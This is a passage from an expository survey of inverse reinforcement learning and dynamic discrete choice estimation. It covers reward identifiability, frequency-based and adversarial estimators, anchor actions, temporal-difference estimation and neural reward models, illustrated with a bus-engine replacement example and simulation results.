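log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − β₁ E₁[V₁(s′)|s,a] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − β₂ E₂[V₂(s′)|s,a]

These are nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues show that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition through reward shaping. Two environments are not enough if a nontrivial pair of potentials, one for each environment, shapes the reward into the same new reward in both.

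Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients in the linear equations has rank 2n − 1. This is one less than the maximum because the constant can never be determined.

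The change in the engine passes the test. Once a lightly worn engine stays in L whatever the owner does, the log odds of keeping it equal the difference in reward, 2. Before the change, the log odds were 1.369, which equals 2 − 0.9[V(L) − V(H)], so V(L) − V(H) was 0.701. With that number, the old data determine every reward up to a single constant. The analyst who predicted the effect of the new oil from a bad anchor could therefore correct the reward after seeing what the owner did.

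Comparing owners who differ in patience can help identify rewards, just as comparing owners who face different transitions can. An owner with β = 0 keeps an engine with probability 0.881 in L and 0.731 in H, and the log odds of these probabilities equal the reward differences, 2 and 1. Comparing this owner with a patient one who has the same rewards then gives V(L) − V(H). Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough if the actions have sufficiently different transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues in which the behaviour of experts with different planning horizons reveals their discount factors as well as their rewards.

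A single agent with a deadline can supply similar variation. Suppose the company will scrap the bus after two more months and the engine is worth nothing afterwards. In the last month the owner behaves like the owner with β = 0. A month earlier, the probabilities of keeping the engine are 0.780 in L and 0.567 in H, and the analyst can calculate the difference in value between the states from the change between the two months. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this method. The reward must not change over time, the analyst must know what the final state is worth, and there must be a date on which the agent could be in any state. An agent whose states alternate between two groups fails the last condition. Adding a bonus to all the states in one group changes no decision, because the agent visits that group at the same times whatever it does.

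These results assume that both agents have the same reward and σ. This is doubtful when the agents are different people. For example, a company with rough roads may hire a more cautious manager. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert while the environment changes. This suits economics, where taxes, prices and technology change often, but the expert's reward still has to stay the same.

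Small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward, especially when the two environments are similar, because their equations are then nearly the same. Sampling error can also give the estimated transition matrix the required rank when the true matrix does not have it. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a margin by which the estimated matrix must pass the rank test.

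In their simulations, the test succeeded for all 100 sets of random transitions they tried, with 18 states and five actions. It also succeeded on a grid of 100 squares where moves went astray at random, whether they changed how often this happened or only the discount factor.

In realistic models, the reward often cannot be determined because the state includes a variable that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. Adding a bonus for sunny days changes no decision, because the owner receives it whatever he does with the engine. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can determine the reward in such a model, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. The missing information is not needed to predict decisions about the engine, but it is needed to estimate what a sunnier climate would be worth to the owner.

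Rolland and colleagues therefore ask a less demanding question: whether every reward that fits the observed experts predicts the same behaviour in a new environment. This holds exactly when data from the new environment would add no information about the reward. They tested this condition on a standard 400-state model of a firm that chooses its investment while its productivity varies at random. Two firms facing different volatility gave a matrix of rank 552 instead of the 799 needed to determine the reward. The data were still enough to predict investment at a volatility of 0.6, although the firms had faced only 0.02 and 0.04. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the data determined the weights exactly.

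They also tried a grid in which a random wind pushes the agent. Adding experts with different wind patterns gave more information up to the fourth expert and none after that. The reward they recovered from four experts was still wrong, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

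## Choice probabilities and anchor actions in inverse reinforcement learning

Fitting the causal-entropy model is slow because the algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues re-solves the soft Bellman equation every time it updates the reward weights θ. Many rewards also explain the same behaviour, so the data cannot determine which one is correct. Econometricians had already addressed the first problem by estimating choice probabilities from observed choice frequencies, and the second by assuming that the reward of one action, the anchor action, is known. IRL researchers have adopted both methods since 2017.

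### Frequencies instead of repeated solutions

Sharma and colleagues brought Hotz and Miller's shortcut into IRL. An analyst with enough demonstrations can estimate π by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. The value of following that policy satisfies

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r_θ(s,a) − log π(a|s) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The term −log π(a|s) is the average shock to the chosen action. The log-sum has gone, so the equation is linear in V. Let F(s,s′) be the probability of moving from s to s′ under the estimated policy, and let u_θ(s) be the average reward in s plus the entropy of the choice there. The solution is

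V = M u_θ, with M = (I − βF)⁻¹

Each entry of M is the expected discounted number of visits to one state when starting from another. M doesn't depend on θ, so the analyst computes it once. For each trial θ, the algorithm multiplies M by u_θ to get V and applies the softmax to get a policy. It then runs the usual forward pass to get the expected feature counts and adjusts θ to bring them closer to the demonstrated counts.

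In the two-state engine example, let c be the cost of a replacement and k the cost of running a heavily worn engine. An owner who starts with a lightly worn engine (L) spends 3.95 discounted periods in L and 6.05 with a heavily worn one (H). Starting from H, the figures are 3.10 and 6.90. Multiplying out gives the log odds of keeping the engine:

in L: 0.844c − 0.449k + 0.131

in H: 0.844c − 1.449k + 0.131

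The dynamic problem is now an ordinary logit model with two explanatory variables. The observed log odds are 1.369 and 0.369, so k = 1 and c = 2, which are the true costs. At other costs the formulas are only approximate, because M describes an owner who keeps following the old policy. At a trial cost of c = 3, the formulas give a 90.1% chance of keeping the engine in L, while a full solution gives 90.4%.

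Sharma and colleagues compared this method with maximum entropy IRL in grid worlds where wind blew the agent to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.3. In the simplest test, the agent had to reach a target and avoid obstacles. In Objectworld, the reward depended non-linearly on the distance to coloured objects, some of which were irrelevant, and a two-layer neural network represented the reward. The table gives computing times for the same number of iterations of each method.

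| Test | Grid | Solving each time (seconds) | Using frequencies (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 32 × 32 | 584 | 271 | 2.2 |
| Fixed target | 64 × 64 | 1,813 | 552 | 3.3 |
| Fixed target | 128 × 128 | 15,062 | 3,119 | 4.8 |
| Objectworld, two colours | 16 × 16 | 1,623 | 296 | 5.5 |
| Objectworld, two colours | 32 × 32 | 9,116 | 1,580 | 5.8 |
| Objectworld, eight colours | 32 × 32 | 19,446 | 4,799 | 4.1 |

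The advantage also grew with the discount factor, because solving the model takes longer as β approaches 1, whereas the time for the frequency method hardly changed. The frequency method's slowest step is inverting the matrix, and the time this takes grows faster than the number of states, so Sharma and colleagues suggest computing M by repeated substitution in very large problems.

The frequency method is faster but needs more demonstrations than maximum entropy IRL. In a 16 × 16 grid divided into blocks with different rewards, both methods did badly with fewer than 20 demonstrations. With a moderate number, maximum entropy IRL approached the expert's performance, while the frequency method lagged behind and its results varied more from run to run. The two matched only above about 60 demonstrations. In Objectworld, the frequency method needed about 40 demonstrations and maximum entropy IRL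 about 20. The speed-up without loss of quality claimed in the abstract therefore holds only when demonstrations are plentiful. Maximum entropy IRL uses the reward features to carry information from one state to another, whereas the frequency method treats each state separately and learns nothing about states that the expert never visited.

As a partial remedy, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed in 2002 using the fitted reward to recompute the choice probabilities, then estimating the reward again from these. Rawat and Rust note that if repeating these steps converges, it gives the same estimate as solving the model fully for every θ. They also point out that an anchor action saves computation. With K features, the method solves K + 1 linear systems, one for each feature and one for the shocks, but only one system if the anchor action's reward is known.

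### Rewards from a classifier

The frequency method still needs the transition probabilities. In robotics these are often unknown, but a learner can try out a policy in a simulator and see what happens. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used such trials to estimate a reward. Their method, called AIRL, trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from those of a learner, while the learner tries to make them indistinguishable. The classifier gives a transition the following probability of being the expert's:

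D(s,a,s′) = exp(f(s,a,s′)) / [ exp(f(s,a,s′)) + π(a|s) ]

Here π is the learner's current policy and f is a function that the classifier learns. The learner receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so it solves the entropy agent's problem with f as the reward.

Suppose the expert keeps a heavily worn engine 59.1% of the time, the learner keeps it 50% of the time, and both encounter heavily worn engines equally often. When the engine is kept, the best classifier assigns a probability of 0.591/(0.591 + 0.5), or 0.54, that the decision was the expert's. The learner receives a reward of 0.17 for keeping the engine and −0.20 for replacing it, so it learns to keep the engine more often. Once the two policies match, the classifier's output D is 1/2 everywhere and f equals log π(a|s).

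Using log π as the reward is unhelpful because the predicted policy then stays the same when the transitions change. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method of this kind that Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, does not recover a reward. Once training converges, its classifier outputs 1/2 for every state and action, so only the policy is useful.

To recover a reward that would carry over, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

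f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + β h(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms are potential shaping. The function h is meant to absorb the value of future states, leaving the true reward in g. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the transitions link the states closely enough. Kang adds that adversarial training must also reach its exact equilibrium, and shows how the result fails when any one of these conditions is dropped.

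If g may depend on the action, every h fits equally well. For any h, the analyst can set g(s,a) = log π(a|s) − βh(s′) + h(s), where s′ is the state that a leads to, and f is unchanged. Restricting g to the state removes this freedom but also rules out some behaviour. In the engine example, keeping leads to H and replacing leads to L, whatever the engine's condition. If the reward depended only on the state, the difference in value between the two actions would therefore be the same in L and H, and the owner would keep the engine equally often in both. The owner actually keeps it 80% of the time in L and 59% in H, so no state-only reward can explain these choices. Rawat and Rust think this restriction rarely holds in economics, where payoffs usually depend on the action.

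Deterministic transitions matter for two reasons. First, f must equal log π(a|s) at the equilibrium, which is one number for each state and action, but g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s) varies with the next state s′. A 2024 variant by Zhan and colleagues fixes this by replacing h(s′) with its average, but a second problem remains. Suppose engines have light, medium or heavy wear. From every state, one action leads to medium wear, and the other leads to light or heavy wear with equal probability. Adding −1, 0 and 1 to the rewards of the three states changes no decision, because the average addition next period is 0 for both actions, so the analyst could not tell whether an owner likes or dislikes wear.

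This ambiguity usually disappears when transitions are more varied. Fu and colleagues report recovering the exact reward in small test problems with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. In each of the 16 states, the average addition must be the same for all four actions. This imposes 48 conditions on 16 numbers, and with random matrices only a constant normally meets them all.

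AIRL imitated experts about as well as GAIL on standard simulated control tasks and did much better when the environment changed. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged "ant" that lost the use of two legs after training. GAIL's policy failed completely, while a learner trained on AIRL's reward developed a new crawling gait. AIRL suits this task because the reward for moving a robot can plausibly depend on the state alone.

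Kang points out that, even at its best, the classifier recovers only log π(a|s), which Hotz and Miller's method obtains from choice frequencies. The classifier adds a way to estimate π in large problems. Fu and colleagues also state that a reward must depend on the state alone to transfer to every environment. This can hold only if the true reward depends on the state alone, since the true reward transfers to every environment whatever it depends on.

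### Deep PQR

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) kept the classifier but used an anchor action to separate present from future rewards. PQR stands for policy, Q and reward, which the method estimates in that order with neural networks. The method allows action-dependent rewards and stochastic transitions.

The first step can use any good estimator of the policy. Geng and colleagues use AIRL without the split into g and h, because that is enough to recover log π.

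The second step finds Q for the anchor action a*, whose reward r(s,a*) is known:

Q(s,a*) = r(s,a*) + β E[ Q(s′,a*) − log π(a*|s′) | s, a* ]

The agent always takes the same action in this equation, so solving it is like solving an MDP with one action. The algorithm starts with a guess for Q(·,a*), computes the right-hand side for each recorded use of the anchor, fits a network to the results and repeats. The logit rule then gives the other values:

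Q(s,a) = Q(s,a*) + log π(a|s) − log π(a*|s)

The third step subtracts the future from Q to leave the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[ Q(s′,a*) − log π(a*|s′) | s, a ]

The expression in brackets equals V(s′). The algorithm computes this value for each recorded next state and trains a network to predict it from s and a, so it does not need to estimate the transition probabilities.

Geng and colleagues prove that this procedure uniquely recovers the true reward when the transitions and the policy are known. When the transitions must be estimated from data, they bound the error and show how it shrinks as the sample grows. They also compare the method with AIRL's state-only version on synthetic data and apply it to airlines' decisions to enter markets.

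The error can be large in small samples because the second step adds up mistakes in the anchor's probability over the whole future. Suppose replacing is the anchor in the engine example, with a reward of 0. An analyst observes 60 months in which the engine is lightly worn, and the expected number of replacements is 12. The standard deviation is about 3, so counts of 9 or 15 would be unremarkable. If every other probability is exact, 9 replacements give an estimated reward for keeping the engine in L of 2.64 instead of the true 2, and 15 give 1.54.

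The second step uses only the transitions in which the agent took the anchor action. Replacing the engine is a plausible anchor on economic grounds, but it would be a poor one for this method because Rust's sample of 8,156 decisions contains only 60 replacements. Keeping the engine would supply over 8,000 observations, but its payoff varies with mileage in a way the analyst doesn't know.

### Readers who can quit

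In some settings, one action is both common and easy to value. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments and decide after each episode whether to continue. Lee, Sudhir and Wang gave AIRL a reward that depends on the action and used quitting as the anchor. A reader who quits gets an immediate payoff of 0 and enters a final state in which h is also 0.

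These two zeros determine h in every other state. For a reader who quits, the classifier's function is 0 + β × 0 − h(s), and it must equal log π(quit|s), so

h(s) = −log π(quit|s)

The value of reaching an episode can therefore be read from how few people abandon the story there. If 5% quit at one episode, h is 3.00, and if 20% quit, it is 1.61. The reward for reading on is then

g(s,read) = log π(read|s) + h(s) − β E[h(s′)]

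Suppose that β = 0.9, that 5% of readers quit now, and that 20% will quit at the next episode. The immediate reward for reading on is then 1.50. If only 5% will quit at the next episode, the reward is 0.25, because more of the attraction of reading on lies in what follows. These figures assume shocks with mean zero. A mean of 0.577 would lower each figure by 0.52, since a reader who quits receives no more shocks.

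The exit option fully replaces the state-only condition but only partly replaces the condition of deterministic transitions. Quitting always leads to the same place, so chance doesn't affect the formula for h. But a reader may not know how good the next episode will be, so the reward for reading requires an average over next states. The classifier receives one realised episode at a time, so its split is approximate when the story is unpredictable. Kang likewise finds that adding an anchor to AIRL gives exact recovery only under deterministic transitions.

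Lee, Sudhir and Wang used the chapters' text as the state, represented the reward with neural networks, and allowed for unobserved differences between readers. They then used the estimated model, not a pricing experiment, to predict the effects of pricing policies such as letting readers wait for free access. In these simulations, free access helped readers who were willing to pay a lot get through weaker episodes, and could increase their later purchases. Charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free raised simulated revenue.

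### Fixing an average instead of one action

Many problems have no single action with a known reward. Lars van der Laan, Aurélien Bibaut and Nathan Kallus, in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, require only that the analyst know the average reward in each state under some reference policy ν:

Σ_a ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

Here g is a known function of the state, not AIRL's estimated reward. The analyst first solves a linear Bellman equation in which the agent follows ν and receives log π(a|s) − g(s):

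q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) q̄(s′), where q̄(s) = Σ_a ν(a|s) q(s,a)

The reward is then

r(s,a) = g(s) + q(s,a) − q̄(s)

Substituting the first formula into the second gives log π(a|s) + βE[q̄(s′)] − q̄(s). This is log π shaped by q̄, so it explains the observed behaviour, and its average under ν is g(s) by construction. For the engine, a reference policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 and an average of zero give q̄ = −8.21 in L and −8.01 in H, and the resulting rewards sum to zero in each state. Deep PQR needs a further regression to separate the reward from Q, but here the solution for q already contains everything needed to compute the reward. A classifier estimates log π and regressions solve for q, as the title of an earlier paper in this line of work, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), suggests.

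Assuming that the average reward is zero is no more believable than assuming that the anchor action's reward is zero, but the general form lets the analyst base g on evidence. If the analyst has a small dataset that records rewards for actions drawn from ν, g(s) is the average recorded reward in each state. The analyst can also start from the total value of a known policy. Suppose the bus company knows that never replacing an engine costs 9 from L and 10 from H. Then the reward for keeping must be −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0 in L and −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1 in H, and the method recovers all four true rewards. If these figures are in dollars, the analyst must also know σ.

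Hao and colleagues show why it helps to estimate the old and new problems together when a learned reward moves to a new environment. Their example is a driving policy learned from experts on a closed test track and then used on city streets. If an analyst estimates the track reward first and then treats it as fixed, any error left in that estimate causes a proportional error in the city solution.

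Joint estimation lets the track reward adjust to what matters in the city, so small errors in the track solution cancel to first order. Sampling error in the transitions of both environments remains. Unlike estimating the reward first, the joint method also needs track data covering the situations a good city driver would meet. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, the results agreed with the theoretical comparison.

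### When an anchor is harmless

Kang calls an anchor a normalisation because it can fit any choices, unlike a state-only reward. Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous", but they are referring to predictions from a wrong payoff. Both are right, and more data on the same behaviour could not show which point matters in a given study.

The outcome depends on how the mistake varies between states. Let e(s) be the amount by which the assumed payoff of the anchor a* exceeds the true one. The estimated rewards are then the true rewards shaped by the potential

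h(s) = −e(s) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a*) h(s′)

So −h(s) is the discounted total of the mistakes that the agent would meet by taking the anchor in every period. If the transitions change from p to p₂, the analyst predicts behaviour as if the true reward had an extra term:

β Σ_s′ [ p(s′|s,a) − p₂(s′|s,a) ] h(s′)

The mistake alters the predicted choices unless h is the same in every state, the change in transitions leaves the average of h unchanged for every action, or the extra term is itself potential shaping under the new transitions.

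In the engine example, setting the payoff of replacing to 0 is wrong by 2 in both states. The potential h is therefore −20 in both, and the extra term is zero under any new transitions. Setting the payoff of keeping to 0 is wrong only in H, where the true payoff is −1. The potential is then −9 in L and −10 in H. When better oil stops a lightly worn engine from wearing, keeping it leads to L instead of H, and the extra term is 0.9 × (−10 + 9) = −0.9. The analyst therefore thinks that keeping beats replacing by 1.1 instead of 2, which is why this anchor predicted too little keeping after the change.

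This casts doubt on a common choice of anchor, doing nothing. Geng and colleagues suggest it as the typical anchor because firms usually earn nothing when they don't sell a good or don't enter a market. In the engine example, doing nothing means keeping the engine, which is the anchor that fails. Doing nothing is a safe anchor when nothing accumulates in the meantime, as for a firm that has never entered a market. It is doubtful for a machine that wears out or a patient whose untreated illness gets worse.

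Quitting a story is a better anchor because nothing follows it, so a mistake about its payoff counts only once, though it can still affect predictions. Suppose readers dislike quitting at a cliffhanger, so that quitting has a true payoff of −0.5 there and 0 at other episodes. Then h takes the same values. If the analyst knows how much readers mind paying, a new price adds a known amount to the payoff of reading, and the mistake doesn't affect the predicted response. But rearranging the story so that an ordinary episode leads to a cliffhanger changes the transitions, and the analyst would then overstate the reward for reading that episode by 0.45.

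## Machine-learning estimators in structural econometrics

Estimating choice probabilities from frequencies works when the data contain many observations of each state, but economic data often don't. A firm deciding whether to enter a market may consider five continuous variables. Dividing each into ten levels gives 100,000 states, more than the number of firms in most panels. The analyst also needs a table of transition probabilities between these states for each action, and each table has ten billion entries.

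Econometricians have used two machine-learning tools to deal with these difficulties. Prediction methods such as random forests and neural networks combine data from similar states, so the analyst does not have to count choices separately in each one. Temporal-difference learning uses recorded transitions directly, without estimating p(s′|s,a).

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton formulated in 1988, estimates the value of following a fixed policy. The algorithm keeps an estimate for each state and action. After each step, it compares the estimate for that step's state and action with the reward received plus β times the estimate for the next state and action. The difference is the TD error, and the algorithm adjusts the first estimate to close a small fraction of it.

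Suppose an analyst wants the discounted number of replacements that follow when the owner of the two-state engine keeps a lightly worn one. The true figure is 3.10 and the current guess is 3. In the next record, the owner keeps a lightly worn engine, finds it heavily worn a month later and replaces it. If the guess for replacing a heavily worn engine is 4, the target is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the TD error is 3.6 − 3 = 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the guess rises to 3.06. Records in which the owner keeps the heavily worn engine instead lower the guess. Because the two kinds of record appear in their true proportions, the guess settles near the right average without an estimate of their probabilities.

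Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, apply this idea to Hotz and Miller's method. If the reward is θ·f(s,a) and σ = 1, the value of an action is Q(s,a) = θ·R(s,a) + B(s,a). R is the familiar sum of discounted features that the agent can expect after taking the action, and B collects the shocks that it can expect to enjoy later:

B(s,a) = β E[ −log π(a′|s′) + B(s′,a′) | s, a ]

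For keeping a lightly worn engine, R is 3.104 replacements and 3.670 periods of running a worn engine, and B is 5.607. If a replacement costs 2 and each period of running a worn engine costs 1, Q is −2 × 3.104 − 3.670 + 5.607 = −4.27, which matches the value from the soft Bellman equation. Neither R nor B depends on θ, so the only remaining step is an ordinary logit.

Both terms average over the next state and the next choice, which the log records. Adusumilli and Eckardt give two ways to use these records. The first approximates R by a weighted sum ω·φ(s,a) of chosen functions, such as polynomials in the state variables. TD learning stops adjusting the weights when the TD error is uncorrelated with every one of these functions, and that condition has an explicit solution:

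ω = E[ φ (φ − βφ′)ᵀ ]⁻¹ E[ φ f ]

Here φ′ is φ at the next state and action. The analyst replaces the expectations with sample averages and solves one linear system, with 16 or 17 unknowns in the main simulation. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a semi-gradient method because the update holds the estimate of the future term fixed, although that estimate also depends on ω. With one function for each state-action pair, the result equals the frequency estimate. With fewer, the error can be up to 1/(1 − β) times that of the best fit the functions allow, or 20 times at β = 0.95.

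The second method, approximate value iteration, refits a prediction repeatedly, as Deep PQR does for its anchor action. Each round predicts f(s,a) + βR(s′,a′) from s and a, for example with a random forest or a neural network. This method is slower than the semi-gradient method and sensitive to the starting guess. Adusumilli and Eckardt suggest 20 rounds as a default, but at β = 0.95 their error bound allows 38% of the first guess's error to remain after 20 rounds. They suggest starting from the average of f divided by 1 − β, or from the semi-gradient estimate.

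### Making the standard errors valid

B contains the logarithm of an estimated choice probability, but small errors in that probability have little effect. If the owner keeps the engine 80% of the time, the average of −log π is 0.500. An analyst who wrongly puts the probability at 75% gets 0.507. The average is lowest, and therefore flat, at the true probability, so a small error has only a second-order effect.

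Errors in R and B are more serious. With continuous states they shrink more slowly than 1/√n as the number n of agents grows, and the estimate of θ inherits the slower rate. The usual standard errors are then wrong. Adusumilli and Eckardt correct for this by adding a term to each record's contribution to the gradient of the log-likelihood:

λ(s,a) × { θ·f(s,a) + β[ −log π(a′|s′) + Q(s′,a′) ] − Q(s,a) }

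The braces hold the TD error for Q. It averages zero when Q is right, so the extra term does not change the answer that unlimited data would give. The factor λ(s,a) measures how strongly an error in Q at that state and action would move the estimate of θ. An error there also contaminates the values of whatever tends to come before it, so λ satisfies a recursion that runs backwards in time:

λ(s,a) = ψ(s,a) + β E[ λ(s⁻,a⁻) | s, a ]

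where ψ is minus the gradient contribution and (s⁻,a⁻) is the previous state and action. The analyst can estimate λ with the same TD methods, reading the log in reverse. The procedure also splits the sample in two, so that each half supplies the value terms for the other.

With the correction, the error in θ shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate, the estimate is approximately normal, and its standard errors are valid. The proof assumes Gumbel shocks, a known β, a reward linear in θ, choice probabilities bounded away from zero, and a population that has settled into its long-run distribution over states. The errors in the estimates of R, B, λ and π must also shrink faster than n^(−1/4). A neural network meets this rate for R and B if both functions have at least as many derivatives as there are state variables.

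Adusumilli and Eckardt tested the estimators on a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. The model has seven parameters, five continuous state variables and β = 0.95, and each of the 1,000 simulated datasets covers 3,000 firms over two periods.

| Estimator | Total mean squared error | Seconds per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-gradient | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| Semi-gradient, corrected | 0.105 | 3.70 |
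| Value iteration with random forests | 0.067 | 44.69 |
| Value iteration with random forests, corrected | 0.097 | 76.55 |
| Euler-equation estimator | 0.068 | 0.99 |
| Frequencies in 16 groups of states | 1.109 | 0.94 |

The TD estimators are more than ten times as accurate as the frequency method, though that method is a weak benchmark here because 3,000 firms were too few to fill more than 16 groups. The Euler-equation estimator is as accurate as the best TD estimator, but it applies only when the agent controls no state variable except its past action. The correction made the estimates slightly worse in every case, because there was little bias to remove and splitting the sample added noise. The figures measure the accuracy of the estimates of θ, not how often a confidence interval contains the true value.

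In a second test, five firms compete to enter a market. TD learning saves a great deal of computation in this setting because the data record what the rivals did, so the analyst does not have to average over their possible actions. Adusumilli and Eckardt conclude that the choice of basis functions has only a small effect, which is fair for three of the four parameters but not for the effect of an extra rival on profit. That parameter has a true value of 1, and with 1,000 markets its average estimate was 0.90 with second-order polynomials, 0.69 with third-order and 0.51 with fourth-order. With 3,000 markets, the fourth-order average was still only 0.82. Choosing the polynomial by its squared TD error on held-out data led to the second-order one each time.

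### Why the squared TD error is biased

An analyst who wants a flexible reward rather than θ·f would naturally train a neural network for Q by gradient descent on the squared TD error. This gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data. For a given state and action,

E[ (r + βV(s′) − Q)² ] = ( r + β E[V(s′)] − Q )² + β² Var( V(s′) )

The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error, which is zero at the true Q. The second is the variance of the next state's value, which is not zero there. Since V(s′) also comes from the network, training can reduce the total by making the values of different next states more alike than they really are.

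Suppose a mechanic fits a part that is equally likely to be good or bad. In the next period a good part yields 1, a bad part yields 0, and the problem ends. There is no discounting. The true values are 1 for a good part, 0 for a bad one and 0.5 before the part's quality is known. At these values the expected squared TD error is 0.25, all from the step that reveals the quality. The error is lowest, at 0.125, when the values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. Minimizing it therefore gives wrong values, even though good parts always yield 1 in the data.

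If the analyst could draw two independent next states from the same state and action, multiplying the two TD errors would remove the variance. A log contains only one such draw, which reinforcement learning researchers call the double sampling problem. Kang and colleagues present it as a general weakness of TD methods, but it does not affect Adusumilli and Eckardt's estimators, which hold the guess about the future fixed at each update. Their semi-gradient formula does need a linear approximation, and repeated prediction can diverge when the prediction method cannot represent the successive targets. Adusumilli and Eckardt rule out this divergence by assuming that the method can approximate every target.

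### GLADIUS

Kang and colleagues remove the variance with a second neural network. Their algorithm is GLADIUS, short for Gradient-based Learning with Ascent-Descent for Inverse Utility learning from Samples. One network represents Q, and the other, ζ(s,a), predicts V(s′) from the current state and action. For each record, the objective is

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = a*] × { ( r(s,a*) + βV(s′) − Q(s,a) )² − β² ( V(s′) − ζ(s,a) )² }

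where π_Q is the softmax of Q and a* is an anchor action with a known reward. The first term fits the observed choices. The second applies only to records of the anchor action, where the reward is known and the analyst can check the Bellman equation.

The best prediction of V(s′) is its mean, so a well-trained ζ makes the subtracted term equal to the variance. The algorithm alternates between improving ζ's predictions, which raises the objective because the prediction error enters with a minus sign, and changing Q to lower the objective. If ζ were fixed and inaccurate, changing Q could lower the objective by moving V(s′) away from the prediction. After training, the reward is r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a), so the analyst never estimates p. If transitions are deterministic, there is no variance and the second network is unnecessary.

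Training a neural network usually isn't guaranteed to find the best fit. Kang and colleagues prove that training GLADIUS is, because its objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under this condition, the squared size of the gradient is at least proportional to the gap between the loss and its minimum, so training cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. The typical error in Q has one part that shrinks with the number of training steps T as T^(−1/4) and another that shrinks with the number of records N as N^(−1/2), so halving the first part takes 16 times as many steps and halving the second takes four times as many records.

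The proof assumes that the network can represent the true Q and can adjust the Q value of every sampled state and action independently. Independent adjustment requires at least as many weights as there are such values. But if most states appear only once, a second network flexible enough to reproduce every record would predict each V(s′) perfectly, so the subtracted term would be zero and the bias would return. That network has to smooth over similar states to estimate a variance.

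Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on simulated buses with 20 mileage levels, a running cost of 1 per level, a replacement cost of 5, β = 0.95 and 100 periods of data per bus. The table gives the average percentage error in the estimated rewards. Only Rust's method used the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the cost.

| Buses | Rust's method | GLADIUS | Clustering similar states | Fitting choices only |
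|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 80.55 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 3.13 | 71.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | out of memory | 46.45 |

Surprisingly, GLADIUS beats a correctly specified model with known transitions, largely because the error measure weights each mileage by how often it occurs. In the detailed results for 1,000 buses, 71% of the decisions to keep an engine came at the lowest mileage level, where GLADIUS had no error to three decimal places and Rust's method was about 1% off. At the second level, GLADIUS was 3% off. At the tenth, which did not appear in the sample of kept engines, it was 6% off, while the linear cost function held Rust's method to within about 1%.

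Kang and colleagues then added variables that affect neither the rewards nor the mileage. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.24% with two such variables to 6.07% with 20 and 11.35% with 100. A method that has to tabulate states could not attempt this. However, the test measures how well GLADIUS ignores noise, and a problem in which many variables interact would be harder. The convergence guarantee does not cover the larger tests, because the network has too few weights. With 100 irrelevant variables, almost every sampled state is unique, which gives about 160,000 Q values, far more than the number of weights in a network with two hidden layers of ten units. The guarantee also gives only a rate of convergence, not a confidence interval for any particular reward.

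### Neural rewards with estimated transitions

Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, keep the transition model and make only the reward flexible. They assume a finite set of states and estimate the transition probabilities beforehand. They aim to reduce the computation needed for training. When the reward is θ·f, the value terms can be solved for once, but training a neural network normally requires solving a large system of equations again each time the weights change.

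Their solution exchanges the order of the calculation. The frequency method solves V = u_θ + βFV, where u_θ is the average reward plus entropy in each state and F the transition matrix under the estimated policy. For any weights w on the states,

w·V = λ·u_θ, where λ = w + βFᵀλ

The equation for λ does not contain θ. In the engine example, both choice probabilities depend on V(L) − V(H). Setting w to 1 for L and −1 for H gives λ = (0.844, −0.844), so V(L) − V(H) is 0.844 times the difference in u_θ, whatever the costs. Oğuz and Bray take a few more random combinations of the log-odds equations than there are parameters, solve for one λ per combination, and then choose θ to make all the combinations hold as closely as possible. Once the λs are known, evaluating a new θ takes almost no computation.

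Oğuz and Bray tested their estimator on a simulated grocery store that decides how much stock to order, with about a million observations. With 5,400 states, finding the λ vectors took 872 seconds and each training run took about 20 more. One run of Rust's method took five days on average, even with a seven-day limit. With 540 states and a single starting point, their estimator was 435 to 7,575 times faster than Rust's method, depending on the network and the optimiser. Its best fits explained about 97% of the variation in the true storage cost, roughly the same as the best fits from slower methods.

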